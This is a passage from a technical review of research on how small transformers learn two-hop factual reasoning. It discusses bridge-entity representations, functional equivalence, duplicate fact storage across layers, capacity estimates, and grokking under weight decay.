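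The looped model feeds each entity it finds back into the same four layers, which favors a common format for entities more strongly than an ordinary transformer's design does. In the eight-layer model, the upper layers might rely on a similarly compact component of S[5, r1], or they might have learned to accept several different vectors for Bo. States can be interchangeable without being similar, so patching alone can't measure their similarity. That requires comparing the vectors directly, for example by cosine similarity.

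## Why different routes to the same bridge entity come to look alike

About 20 facts lead to each entity in the random graph. Bo is Ana's teacher and Dia's coach, and about 18 other facts end in his name. Each of these facts produces its own vector at S[5, r1], because that state depends only on the first two tokens of the question. Patching shows that a trained model can use these vectors interchangeably. Ye and colleagues also measured whether the vectors point in the same direction.

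For each bridge entity b, they averaged the vectors v that come from ID facts into a centroid c, and then computed two scores:

ID cohesion = average of cos(v, c) over the ID facts that lead to b

OOD alignment = average of cos(v, c) over the OOD facts that lead to b

They averaged each score over all bridge entities and tracked both through training. ID cohesion rose steadily, along with accuracy on unseen ID chains. OOD alignment began to rise later, along with accuracy on chains with an OOD first hop. A two-dimensional map of the vectors for one randomly chosen entity shows the same order. The vectors were scattered during memorization, then the ID vectors clustered, and finally the OOD vectors moved into the same cluster.

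The two scores have different baselines. Each ID vector is part of its own centroid, so even 19 unrelated vectors of equal length would have a cohesion of 1/√19, or about 0.23, whereas an unrelated OOD vector would score 0. This difference accounts for part of any early gap between the curves. Neither score subtracts the similarity between states of different entities, so both would rise if all the states at this position drifted in a common direction. But such a drift should have raised both scores at the same time, and OOD alignment rose later.

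### Clusters and accuracy

Ye and colleagues argue that clustering is necessary for generalization but not sufficient. The model has to form a consistent state for Bo and also learn how to use it. They suggest that their eight-layer model learned both at once, so cohesion and accuracy rose together and looked like cause and effect.

Their evidence comes from a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained on the same data. Its ID cohesion levelled off early, while accuracy on unseen ID chains improved only gradually. They conclude that the second hop was limiting accuracy. Later in training, accuracy on chains with an OOD first hop fluctuated widely, and OOD alignment fluctuated with it. These matching fluctuations are better evidence of a connection than a shared rise would be, since any two quantities that improve with training rise together.

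They also cite a run on three-hop chains, with 1,000 entities and 100 relations. These chains have two bridge entities, which the experimenters measured at S[5, r1] and S[6, r2]. According to the main text, clusters formed early in this run too, but according to the appendix on this run, both cohesion scores rose "in concert" with accuracy. The evidence that clusters form well before accuracy rises therefore comes mostly from the Qwen run.

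Ye and colleagues' results suggest that alignment is necessary for handling new first hops. OOD alignment stayed low in the runs with 50% or 30% ID facts, where the model never learned to handle them. With 80% ID facts, alignment and accuracy rose together. When they removed the atomic examples of all ID facts, accuracy on chains with an OOD first hop stayed near chance. Without those examples, nothing tied the states in the training chains to the names that the OOD facts taught the model to produce.

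These results fit the claim, but a change in the data could affect clustering and accuracy separately. A stricter test would add a training penalty that keeps the vectors for Bo apart and then check whether the model still learns to answer unseen chains.

Pressure to keep the weights small probably helps make the vectors similar, because one state for Bo lets the upper layers use a single copy of each fact about him. In their simpler graph, Lin and colleagues found that stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights moved the state for "Ana, teacher" closer to the state for "Bo" as an input. This alignment appeared before accuracy rose. However, they did not compare two routes with each other, and they judged closeness partly from a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances.

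*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) proves that training can produce this kind of alignment in a much simpler model, with one attention step and a linear layer. The model learns that two entities share one property and that one of them has a further property. Training gives the two entities nearly parallel vectors, and the further property then transfers to the other entity. If we treat "Ana, teacher" and "Dia, coach" as the two entities, their shared property is the answer Bo, and the further property is that "neighbour" leads to Cy.

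In the proof, transfer depends on the order of training. A model transfers the further property if it learns the shared property first or learns everything together, but if it learns the further property before the similarity, it can fit all its training data and still fail to transfer. The two-hop models train on atomic facts and chains together, which corresponds to the case where transfer succeeds. But the proof requires facts about shared properties to appear more often than the others, and it assumes that the two parts of the model are trained one after the other. It shows that ordinary gradient descent can align such vectors, but not whether the eight-layer model aligns them for the same reason.

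### Beginnings that give the same answers

Chang and colleagues start from the training data instead of the vectors. They grade the evidence that two beginnings are functionally equivalent by the number of contexts the two share. "Ana, teacher" and "Dia, coach" are functionally k-equivalent if the training data meet two conditions:

- at least k second relations occur after both beginnings;
- the answer is the same in every such case.

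Suppose that Lou's uncle is also Bo, and that the training set contains these chains:

| Beginning | brother | employer | neighbour | landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, teacher | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dia, coach | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lou, uncle | no | yes | yes | yes |

"Ana, teacher" and "Dia, coach" share two contexts, brother and employer, so they are functionally 2-equivalent. A learner that requires only two shared contexts can replace one with the other and answer "Ana, teacher, neighbour" from "Dia, coach, neighbour". It can also answer "Ana, teacher, landlord", although Ana's beginning and Lou's share only one context, because Dia's beginning connects them. A learner that requires three shared contexts cannot answer either question.

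The k-coverage of a training set contains every question that such replacements can connect to a training question, in any number of steps. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization within this coverage. Coverage depends only on the data, so experimenters can compute it before they train a model. A learner that relies only on replacements has no basis for answering questions outside the coverage.

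Their two random functions over 50 tokens allow about 61,000 different training chains, because they made 70% of each function's inputs available for training. With 10,000 of these chains in the training set and no atomic facts, two beginnings with the same intermediate value share about one context on average:

35 × (10,000 / 61,000)² ≈ 0.9

Here 35 is the average number of third tokens available after a given intermediate value. Most direct evidence is therefore thin. With only 5,000 training chains, every ID test question already fell within 1-coverage, but the model still did not answer them all correctly. Chang and colleagues graded each test question by the highest k at which the coverage still included it, and this grade predicted how early and how reliably the model answered it.

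The internal states followed the same pattern. For each layer and position, Chang and colleagues computed

gap = average cosine within a bridge group − average cosine between groups

A bridge group contains all the states with the same intermediate value. The subtraction removes the similarity common to all states, which Ye and colleagues' scores include. The gap was larger for questions with a higher k, and questions outside the coverage showed no clusters. So a model can form clusters for bridge entities that never appear by name in its training data.

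To check whether the clustered states affect the answer, Chang and colleagues used their graded version of causal tracing. If t* is the answer to the question that supplies the replacement state, the measure is

effect = (P_patched(t*) − P_normal(t*)) / (P_other(t*) − P_normal(t*))

An effect of 1 means that one state carries the whole difference between the questions. The effect was strong in the lower layers at the second token, where the clusters were, and its pattern was similar at every level of k. This shows that the model uses the states in which clusters form. It doesn't show that tighter clusters improve the answers, because the experiment replaced whole states without varying how tight the clusters were.

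The clustered states are the ones that matched no token under the logit lens. When Chang and colleagues added all 2,500 atomic examples, the states did match the right tokens. They attribute this to the atomic examples, but in that run they also switched to using the same function for both hops.

### How much data the replacements need

Chang and colleagues also prove how many training chains a learner needs before replacements can reach every ID question. For n tokens, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the number is

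N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

A rough count shows where the exponent comes from. If the training set contains a fraction p of the n³ possible questions, two beginnings share about n·p² contexts. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (n·p²)^k. About n beginnings lead to each intermediate value, and each must share at least k contexts with at least one of the others, so n·(n·p²)^k must be about 1. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives the formula.

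The exponent is 2 if the learner needs one shared context, 2.25 if it needs two, and 2.33 if it needs three. It approaches 2.5 as k, the number of shared contexts needed, grows. A table of answers would need an exponent of 3, because it has to contain nearly every question.

Chang and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.26 in their standard GPT-2 model, which has 96 million weights. The exponent was 2.13 in a model with 68 million weights and 2.28 in one with 1.5 billion, so size made little difference. If exact, 2.26 would mean that the model needs about two shared contexts, but the measurement isn't precise enough to establish that. They varied n only from 50 to 200, and each measured threshold could be too high by up to a quarter of its value. Over such a short range, errors of this size could shift the exponent by about 0.2. The result still supports the general account and rules out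 a table.

The same kind of count helps explain a result from Wang and colleagues. In their graph, each ID fact leads to about 19 others, and φ of the resulting chains are in the training set. Two ID routes to Bo therefore share about 19 × (φ/19)² = φ²/19 contexts.

| φ | Average number of shared contexts |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 7.2 | 2.7 |
| 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 18.0 | 17.1 |

Increasing φ fivefold multiplies the shared contexts by 25, which fits the much faster generalization at high φ. The number of entities doesn't appear in the formula, and Wang and colleagues found that it hardly mattered. Each entity in the graph has about 20 facts leading to it and 20 leading away, however many entities there are. In Chang and colleagues' task, both numbers grow with n, so the amount of data per token has to grow too.

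Wang and colleagues instead attribute the effect of φ to how many fewer facts the staged circuit has to store than the memorizing solution. Both explanations predict faster generalization at higher φ, and both could be right.

### When one token affects the answer twice

In the two-hop task, "teacher" matters only because it leads to Bo. Chang and colleagues also built a task in which the middle token affects the answer by two routes. It helps to determine the intermediate value, and the second function also reads it directly:

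t = f2(f1(h, r1), r1, r2)

It is as if Bo introduced his pupils to one neighbour and the people he coaches to another. "Ana, teacher" and "Dia, coach" still both lead to Bo, but adding "neighbour" now gives different answers. Only beginnings with the same relation are interchangeable, such as "Ana, teacher" and "Eli, teacher" if Bo teaches both.

This leaves far less evidence. With 50 tokens and 70% of the inputs available, a beginning could stand in for about 35 others in the ordinary task, but only 0.7 on average in the two-route task. On the ordinary task, the model went from failure to complete success at about 20,000 training chains. When Chang and colleagues gave it the same number of further passes through the data on the two-route task, it still fell short with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible chains. A model with 1.5 billion weights did no better. Training models to write the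 intermediate value first helped but did not remove the problem.

After 36,000 passes, the standard model reached an accuracy of 0.96, but its states for the same intermediate value, b, still did not form a cluster. The gap was close to zero when Chang and colleagues grouped the states by b alone, and high when they grouped them by b and r1 together.

The gap for b alone is close to zero, which suggests that the model learned a separate state for each combination. If it had stored Bo and "teacher" in separate parts of the vector, the states for "Ana, teacher" and "Dia, coach" would have shared the Bo part, and the gap would have been clearly above zero. This result also limits the claim that clustering is necessary, because a model can answer nearly all the questions without a common state for the bridge entity. Similar states do seem necessary for beginnings that behave alike, which in the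 ordinary two-hop task are exactly the beginnings with the same bridge.

### Reasoning or pattern matching

Wang and colleagues define reasoning as the "induction and application of inference rules" and call their models implicit reasoners. Their model answers unseen chains by finding the bridge entity and applying the second relation to it. Zhang and colleagues likewise contrast a consistent representation of the bridge entity with "surface-level pattern matching". But Chang and colleagues count generalization as pattern matching if it relies on fragments observed to behave alike, even when it produces a consistent representation.

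Part of this disagreement is about words. Zhang and colleagues use "pattern matching" to mean a method that relies only on surface tokens. Chang and colleagues also include a method that groups "Ana, teacher" with "Dia, coach" and uses the group to find the answer. The same model can therefore count as reasoning under Zhang and colleagues' definition and as pattern matching under Chang and colleagues' definition. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and suggest that their circuit explains earlier findings that transformers reduce compositional reasoning to "linearized pattern matching".

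The two descriptions also agree on the main results. Both predict that the model will answer a new chain correctly if each hop appears in other training chains and those chains share enough contexts. Both predict failure if (Bo, neighbour, Cy) is never a second hop in training. In one description, the reason is that the upper layers lack the fact. In the other, it is that no replacement leads to a training question with the right answer.

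Coverage, which Chang and colleagues define for questions of a fixed length, excludes chains with an OOD first hop. If (Ana, teacher, Bo) is an OOD fact, no training chain begins with "Ana, teacher", so that beginning shares no context with any other. But the models of Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues eventually answer such chains when the second hop is an ID fact.

The replacement account can still be consistent with this if the end of the question also counts as a context. "Ana, teacher" and "Dia, coach" both have the answer Bo when nothing follows them, so they share one context. A single shared context is weak evidence, which would explain why success comes late. But it doesn't explain why Ye and colleagues' model failed when only half the facts were ID, since each OOD fact still had about ten ID facts with the same answer.

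Ye and colleagues call this apparent generalization illusory. They say that the model "cheats", because training on ID facts happens to align the states that OOD facts produce. This seems too strong. The first half of a two-hop question is identical to the atomic question, so performing the first hop inside a chain is not a separate skill that the model could have failed to learn. The model produces a state for Bo and uses it correctly. Their result does show that this ability depends on the mix of training data.

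The replacement account does particularly well on the experiment by Venuto and Venuto, who added a second version of every atomic fact with a placeholder in front. They don't discuss functional equivalence, but their results largely follow from it. "Placeholder, Bo" and "Dia, coach" are now two beginnings that give the same answers when the same relation follows. In their smaller graph, with φ at 12.6, they share about 12.6 contexts on average. An OOD chain then takes two replacements:

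1. "Ana, teacher" becomes "Dia, coach", because both have the answer Bo on their own.
2. "Dia, coach" becomes "placeholder, Bo", because the two share many second relations.

The resulting question, "placeholder, Bo, neighbour", is in the training set with the answer Cy.

This also accounts for the two failures in their experiment. The second replacement needs both the training chains and ID facts in the new format, because only ID facts occur in those chains. When Venuto and Venuto gave only some of the OOD facts the new format, the model succeeded on only part of the OOD chains, as coverage would predict. But in the graph of the original size, the same change led to no success. They suggest that the lower density of relations may be responsible, or that generalization had only been delayed.

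The staged circuit is consistent with these results if the new format makes the model store OOD facts in its upper layers, but it doesn't predict which examples must share a format for this to happen. Coverage doesn't involve layers, so it can't predict that Bo appears at S[5, r1] or that blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 destroys the answer. Chang and colleagues found similar scaling in Mamba, an architecture without attention, which fits a theory about data but reveals little about the circuit in a transformer.

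In the two-route task, the model forms separate states for the same bridge entity when different relations lead to it. The replacement account predicts this result, which contradicts the expectation that each bridge entity has one common state. The standard two-hop data can't distinguish between these predictions because, once the bridge is known, the answer doesn't depend on the first relation.

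By contrast, models that reuse their layers and are trained on the original data can answer OOD chains, which lie outside the coverage. Chang and colleagues call this shared-operator generalization and treat it as a separate mechanism from pattern matching. If reasoning means applying a rule to any fact the model knows, these models come much closer to it than the ordinary transformer does.

Success on new combinations can mislead in another way. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict the result of several string operations in a row, such as sorting letters and keeping only vowels. The models did well on new sequences of operations when the training set contained another sequence with the same overall effect. Without such equivalents, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

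This shortcut can't explain the two-hop results, because in a random graph two different pairs of relations almost never have the same effect on every entity. But the usual test doesn't require the model to handle new pairs of relations. With φ at 9.0, the 342,000 training chains cover 40,000 pairs, an average of between eight and nine chains per pair. The model was therefore almost certainly trained on "teacher, neighbour" with other people before being tested on the question about Ana.

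An experiment with the original two-hop task could separate the two descriptions more cleanly. Suppose we divide the routes to each person, and that person's outgoing relations, into two groups each. The training chains combine the first group of routes only with the first group of relations, and the second only with the second. Every fact still appears in its proper role, but routes from different groups share no second relation. We then test chains that cross the groups.

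If the lower layers identify Bo from the atomic facts and the upper layers can apply any stored relation to him, the model should learn the crossed chains about as early as other unseen chains. If the model instead depends on shared contexts, it should learn the crossed chains much later, because only the atomic questions connect the two groups of routes.

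## Whether the upper layers keep a second copy of the facts

If the model answers Ana's question with the staged circuit, it must store the fact that Bo's neighbour is Cy twice, once in the lower layers for the question "Bo, neighbour" and once in layers 6 to 8 for "Ana, teacher, neighbour". Wang and colleagues inferred the second copy from the shape of the circuit and did not search the weights for it. The two copies can look different, because the hypothesis requires only that layers 6 to 8 link the states for Bo and "neighbour" to Cy through an association learned separately from the one in the lower layers.

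If the upper layers keep a second copy of the facts, a model can have one copy of a fact without the other, and storing both should use about twice as much of its capacity as storing one.

### Keeping a fact out of the second hop

The failure on OOD chains is only weak evidence for separate copies. An OOD fact appears in no training chain, so the model may not have learned to use it in chains. Ye and colleagues ran a narrower test, in which they removed every training chain that used one of a chosen set of ID facts as its second hop, but kept the chains that used one as the first hop. If (Bo, neighbour, Cy) is such a fact, the model can still train on "Bo, neighbour, employer", but not on "Ana, teacher, neighbour" or "Dia, coach, neighbour".

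Random sampling almost never produces this situation. With φ at 7.2, an ID fact is the second hop of 7.2 training chains on average, so the chance that it is the second hop of none is about e^−7.2, or 0.07%, which is about 28 of the 38,000 ID facts.

The model failed on unseen chains that needed a removed fact as the second hop. Its accuracy on other chains did not drop, even when they used the same fact as the first hop. For example, with the fact about Bo's neighbour removed, the model could still go from Bo to his neighbour and then to the neighbour's employer, but it could not find Bo's neighbour when it first had to find Bo.

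Ye and colleagues first ran this test with a training set that contained only chains. No example gave Cy as the answer to "Bo, neighbour", so the model might have failed because it had never learned to name Cy in response to those tokens. They then repeated the test with all the atomic facts in the training set, including "Bo, neighbour" with the answer Cy. The model still failed when the question reached Bo through Ana.

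They also grouped facts by how many training chains used them as second hops, and compared the groups at a checkpoint where accuracy had reached about 50%. The more often a fact had served as a second hop, the more accurately the model answered unseen chains that ended with it. This suggests that the model learns second hops fact by fact. If it were learning a single skill, such as passing any bridge entity to a common store, accuracy should have risen at about the same rate for all facts. However, the replacement account predicts the same pattern, because each additional chain that reaches Bo and then ends in "neighbour" is another possible substitute for Ana's.

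### A missing fact or an unusable one

A second hop can also fail when the upper layers contain the fact, because the first hop may pass them Bo in a form they cannot use. Models that run the same layers twice need only one copy of each fact, and they largely avoid the failure on OOD second hops. They still fail sometimes, so a failed second hop does not prove that a fact is missing.

The looped model that *DiscoLoop* examines could answer every atomic question in a single pass. The second pass used the same weights, so it had access to every fact. The model found the bridge entity but still answered only 8.3% of OOD chains correctly. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% only with the adjustment to the bridge state described earlier.

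He and colleagues found a related limit when they taught 2,000 new facts to models with shared layers after the models' main training had finished. The models could soon use a new fact as the first hop, but they failed when a question needed one as the second hop, even though they had found the right bridge entity.

In the ordinary eight-layer model, a problem of form is a less likely explanation. When Ye and colleagues removed some second hops, the model could still use Bo's state to find his employer, and it could still find other people's neighbours. The upper layers could therefore evidently use both the state for Bo and the state for "neighbour". Only the combination of the two failed, which suggests that the association between them and the answer was missing.

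Success on a chain does not prove that a model holds a second copy either. Lin and colleagues trained models without any chains, on atomic facts and on examples that map each bridge entity to itself. Even a one-layer model, which cannot hold facts at two depths, answered unseen chains in their simplest graph. This model adds up a row of scores for each input token. According to their analysis, training makes the row for Ana resemble the row for Bo, including its high score for Cy, so the model associates Ana directly with Cy.

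This shortcut became less reliable as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine. It probably contributes little in Wang and colleagues' graph, where each entity has 20 relations and no training example maps an entity to itself.

### Counting bits

Johnston and colleagues approached the question by estimating how much information a model has to store. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had found that well-trained transformers can memorize about 2 bits of information per weight. If that limit holds, the size a model needs to learn a dataset indicates how much it has to store.

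Their datasets described N invented people, whose names came from N₀ = 4 × 10¹¹ possible combinations. Each person had 17 relations to other people and four further attributes, such as a birth city, which could only come last in a question. If attribute a has V_a possible values and R is the number of relations, the three methods need the following numbers of bits:

Reused lookup: N log₂ N₀ + N Σ log₂ V_a

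Two lookups: N log₂ N₀ + 2N Σ log₂ V_a

Table of answers: N log₂ N₀ + RN Σ log₂ V_a

The first term is the cost of knowing which names are in the dataset, and the sum runs over all the attributes. For 10,000 people, and counting only the 17 relations, the formulas give these requirements:

| Method | Bits per person | Weights needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Reused lookup | 264 | 1.3 million |
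| Two lookups | 490 | 2.5 million |
| Table of answers | 3,879 | 19 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million weights, a range in which these differences matter. The test would not work on Wang and colleagues' model, because its 57 million weights could hold about 114 million bits (at 2 bits each), while even the memorizing solution needs only about 4 million (382,000 facts at 11 bits each).

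A model that has not learned everything contains less than the full amount of information, so the experimenters subtracted its remaining uncertainty about the answers. For two-hop questions, they had to work out how much of this uncertainty came from each lookup. If a model reuses one lookup and gets each hop right with probability p, it gets the final answer right with probability of about p², plus a small correction for lucky guesses, so the log-probability of one hop is about half that of the answer. For a model with two separate lookups, they estimated the loss for each hop and added the two losses.

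On single facts, the models stored about 1.6 bits per weight, somewhat less than expected. Earlier runs with fewer relations and different training settings had stored closer to 2.

On two-hop questions, the smallest models learned little more than how to guess. Under the formula for two lookups, larger models came close to 2 bits per weight, then levelled off as they learned nearly all of the data. The other two formulas fitted much worse. For example, suppose a model with 2.45 million weights can only just learn the 10,000 people in the table. It stores 2 bits per weight if it uses two lookups, only 1.1 if it reuses one lookup, and an implausible 16 if it uses a table.

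The method also gave sensible results in two cases where one would expect a different answer. When the models wrote out the middle entity before answering, their information content exceeded what two lookups would allow and approached the capacity expected for one reused lookup. The written name lets the model apply the same stored facts again.

In the other case, each person had only four relations, and the training data still contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. Improving on a particular two-hop question then reduced the total loss 2.5 times as much as improving on a particular one-hop question. Small models used most of their capacity to store two-hop answers separately, which left little for the atomic facts that composition requires. Their information content roughly matched the formula for a table, and they failed on every kind of held-out question.

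Storing each fact only once would help most in models this close to their capacity. If they still store each fact twice, the architecture probably allows no better solution, at least when the model must answer immediately.

However, the measurements are not precise enough to establish that the models store exactly two copies. The test assumes both a limit of 2 bits per weight and a particular method, so an error in one assumption can hide an error in the other. If the true limit in these models is 1.6 bits per weight, as measured on single facts, then a model that appears to hold nearly 2 under the formula for two lookups must be storing less than the formula assumes, roughly one and a half copies of each fact on average.

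Johnston and colleagues add that they tested a limited range of sizes and that their estimate is crude when the loss varies a lot between questions. Models with 12 layers showed a similar but less regular pattern, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for four. Information content is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. The models that wrote out the middle entity fitted the formula for one store but never generalized to people who had not appeared in the first position in two-hop training questions.

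### Probes that did not find the bridge

Johnston and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the middle entity from the models' internal states. The loss would be 6.47 for a probe with no information and 0 for a perfect one. In their largest composing model, with 13.6 million weights, the best probe reached 3.67. But a probe for an arbitrary relation of the first person reached 3.76, so the probes could recover hardly more about Ana's teacher than about anyone else connected to her.

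The probes did not separate composing models from memorizing ones either. Among models with about 890,000 weights, the best loss was 5.46 for a composing model and 4.64 for a memorizing one. These two models had trained on different numbers of relations, so the comparison is uneven, but it gives no sign that the bridge is clearer in the composing model.

This seems to conflict with the results of Ye and colleagues, who recovered between 92.1% and 99.9% of the bridge entities that ID facts lead to, without training a probe. The difference in question format described earlier probably explains much of the discrepancy, because only Ye and colleagues' atomic questions train the model to make Bo's name readable at "teacher".

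Multi-token names are probably not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues trained models on entities with two-token names, and after grokking a linear probe could read the second token of the bridge entity perfectly from S[5, r1]. But Johnston and colleagues' probes had to predict the first token of a name, which many unrelated people may share. If the state identifies Bo as a person without encoding the parts of his name, a linear probe could miss him.

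The probes looked for the result of the first hop, so a failure to read Bo from a state does not show where the model stores the name of his neighbour. The same models also failed whenever a second-hop fact was missing from the training chains, which is more relevant to the second-copy hypothesis.

### What layers 6 to 8 learn from an atomic fact

The model can train on (Bo, neighbour, Cy) thousands of times without storing the fact in its upper layers. Zhang and colleagues explain that when the question is "Bo, neighbour", the lower layers have already found Cy by layer 5. The remaining layers only have to turn the state for Cy into an output, which doesn't require them to learn who Bo's neighbour is.

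Their linear map, described earlier, supports this. It is a matrix W that predicts the final state at the relation's position from the state after layer 5:

S[8, p] ≈ W · S[5, p]

W worked for atomic facts it had not been fitted to, so it cannot have contained those facts. This one general conversion was enough to imitate layers 6 to 8, as we would expect if those layers add nothing specific to Bo or his neighbour.

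For two-hop questions, the fit was poor at layer 5 and improved gradually in the layers above. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers perform a nonlinear step that atomic questions do not require. A simpler explanation is that S[5, r2] in the staged circuit represents "neighbour" and contains no information about Bo, so no map, linear or nonlinear, could derive Cy from it. A stricter test would give the map both S[5, r1] and S[5, r2]. If a linear map still failed, that would be better evidence of a lookup in the upper layers.

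The result for atomic questions is therefore more useful. It agrees with the attention-blocking experiment, in which the upper layers hardly needed access to Bo's position to answer "Bo, neighbour".

### Adding the missing copy

Zhang and colleagues then tried to supply the facts that the upper layers seemed to lack. They started with a model that had trained for 3.5 million steps and still failed on chains with an OOD second hop. From its training chains, they collected a state for every entity at S[5, r1] and for every relation at S[5, r2].

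Suppose (Bo, neighbour, Cy) is an OOD fact. The experimenters fed the states for Bo and "neighbour" directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output Cy. They did this for all OOD facts, in several rounds, and began each round with some ordinary training so that the model would keep its existing abilities. None of the training data contained a chain with an OOD fact.

Accuracy improved substantially on chains with an OOD second hop, whether the first hop was ID or OOD. The extra training took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training.

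This is stronger evidence than a correlation between missing training chains and wrong answers, because the experimenters changed what the upper layers had learned about particular facts and many of the failed chains then began to work. Millions of steps of ordinary training had not fixed those chains, so the new examples very probably did. The improvement also means that in many of the failed chains, the lower layers were already supplying a usable bridge entity.

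The experiment is not fully independent of two-hop training. If the staged circuit is right, layer 6 receives almost the same pair of states in these examples as in a real chain, so the examples in effect trained the upper layers on the second half of the missing chains. This should work under the staged circuit, but it could have failed if the upper layers also needed something else from the question.

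The experiment shows that a missing fact can be added to the upper layers, but it doesn't show that ordinary training stores ID facts there in the same way. To test whether it does, one could erase a single ID fact from layers 6 to 8 and check whether the model still answers "Bo, neighbour" but no longer answers "Ana, teacher, neighbour".

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the upper layers the facts as input embeddings. After each pass through the ordinary training data, they fed the embeddings of every atomic fact directly into layer 5 and trained layers 5 to 8 to give the answer. In a second version, they removed the atomic facts from the ordinary data and trained the lower four and upper four layers separately on those facts.

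| Training | ID fact, then OOD fact | OOD fact, then ID fact | Two OOD facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | almost 0% | over 80% | almost 0% |
| Upper half also trained on all facts | nearly 100% | about 6% | about 4% |
| Each half trained on all facts separately | high | 25% | 15% |

With the facts in the upper half, the model completed OOD second hops almost perfectly after an ID first hop. But it now failed on most OOD first hops, which also explains its low accuracy on chains of two OOD facts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning the same atomic facts in two forms interfered with the first hop, and the partial recovery in the second version supports this.

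Having the facts at the right depth is not always enough for a model to answer two-hop questions. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B so that layers 0–12 learned the first-hop facts and layers 12–24 the second-hop facts, but the model could not combine them in new questions. They suspect that the format mismatch described earlier caused this. They also note that each bridge entity in their data belonged to only one two-hop chain, which may have put too little pressure on the model to learn to combine facts.

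## Whether long training builds the circuit or extends it

The model fails on most unseen ID chains when it first fits its training set, but answers nearly all of them several hundred thousand steps later. Wang et al. think the model first memorizes its training chains and then builds the second half of the staged circuit in its upper layers. He et al. argue instead that the path through the bridge entity exists early in training, at least for ID facts, and that long training extends it to more facts.

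If long training builds the circuit, a model whose training stops early can do little more than recall what it memorized. But if long training only extends a circuit that already exists, better data might replace most of that training.

### Why training might favor the staged circuit

Wang and colleagues base their explanation on an idea from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). On this view, grokking occurs when a task has both a memorizing and a generalizing solution, and the generalizing one takes longer to learn but is more efficient. A more efficient solution produces higher scores with weights of the same overall size.

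The loss pushes up the right answer's score in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that answer, while weight decay shrinks every weight. If a model has both a stored answer and a staged route for "Ana, teacher, neighbour", together they bring P close to 1. The push from the loss then becomes very small, and both routes start to shrink. This lowers P slightly and the push returns, but it most strengthens the route that raises the answer's score most for a small change in weights. Over many such corrections, this more efficient route gradually replaces the other.

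The staged circuit has an advantage because chains share its facts. With φ at 9.0, nine training chains on average use the upper-layer copy of (Bo, neighbour, Cy) and help to restore it, while only one training example restores the stored answer to Ana's question. This is a simplification, since AdamW also rescales the updates to each weight. Wang and colleagues counted the facts that each solution must store rather than measuring efficiency directly. At this ratio, the memorizing solution needs nearly five times as many facts as the staged circuit.

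The count also explains why adding entities at a fixed φ did not speed up generalization, because both solutions then grow by the same factor. Varma and colleagues had expected memorization to become less efficient as the training set grows, which implies a critical dataset size. Wang and colleagues suggest a critical data distribution instead.

### What the weight-decay test shows

If training favors the staged circuit because it is more efficient, stronger weight decay should speed up grokking. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on a graph with 2,000 entities and φ = 9.0.

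The timescale fits too, because at the usual settings weight decay is too slow to matter much during the 14,000 steps in which the model fits its training data, but fast enough to remove unused stored answers over the next several hundred thousand steps.

The test is good evidence that decay affects the speed of generalization, but weaker evidence about why. Wang and colleagues report accuracy for these runs, not causal strengths, so we don't know whether the link from S[5, r1] to the answer also grew sooner. Decay might also do something other than penalize extra facts, such as make different states for Bo more alike, as Lin and colleagues' results in a simpler graph suggest.

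The test also does not distinguish between the two accounts. If a path existed from the start and facts joined it one by one, a preference for smaller weights could also make them join sooner.

Wang and colleagues don't describe a run without weight decay, so their test can't show that grokking requires it. Grokking does seem to require it on some other tasks. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes small transformers trained to track the nesting depth of brackets or to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. Across these tasks and earlier runs on modular arithmetic, all 24 runs with weight decay grokked, and none of the 24 without it did.

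Weak weight decay can be enough for grokking on two-hop questions. Kohli and colleagues' looped models still generalized late in training with a coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of the value Wang and colleagues used. Grokking without any weight decay would also be consistent with the efficiency account, because Wang and colleagues expect the optimizer itself to bias training somewhat toward more efficient solutions.

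### Small models that keep their stored answers

Training does not always lead a model to the more efficient solution. In the capacity experiments by Johnston and colleagues, very small models trained on data with only four relations per person kept memorizing answers, even though composition would have worked better.

Johnston and colleagues suspect that the order of learning caused these models to get stuck. With 17 relations, progress on a two-hop question lowers the total loss only about 0.6 times as much as the same progress on a one-hop question, but with four relations it lowers the loss 2.5 times as much.

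With four relations, a model therefore gains more at first by memorizing two-hop answers, and it continues until its capacity runs out. To compose, it would need the atomic facts, but it could make room for them only by forgetting some of those answers, which would raise the loss. The model is then in a local minimum, where any small change makes it worse even though a much better solution exists.

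Lack of training time probably doesn't explain the failure. Johnston and colleagues trained each model until its loss fell by less than 10⁻⁸ per step, which typically took about 10 million steps. One trapped model with about 890,000 weights still had a loss of 3.16 on its questions, compared with 0.19 for the largest composing model. It never fitted its training data, so it never reached the point where grokking starts.

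The pressure to save space was strongest in these models, yet they did not learn the more compact solution. Efficiency may therefore explain which solution a model ends up using once it has both, but not how the staged circuit first forms. The model that Wang and colleagues trained had enough capacity to learn all the atomic facts and all the training chains, and then develop a second hop without first losing any stored answers. This spare capacity may have made the transition possible.

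But composition would also have saved the trapped models less storage. By Johnston and colleagues' formulas, ignoring the storage for names, with 17 relations a table of answers takes 8.5 times as much storage as two lookups, but with four it takes only twice as much. The change to four relations made memorizing more rewarding and composing less so, and the experiment can't show which of these trapped the models. Keeping four relations but using fewer two-hop questions would help to separate the two effects.

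### An early path that takes in more facts

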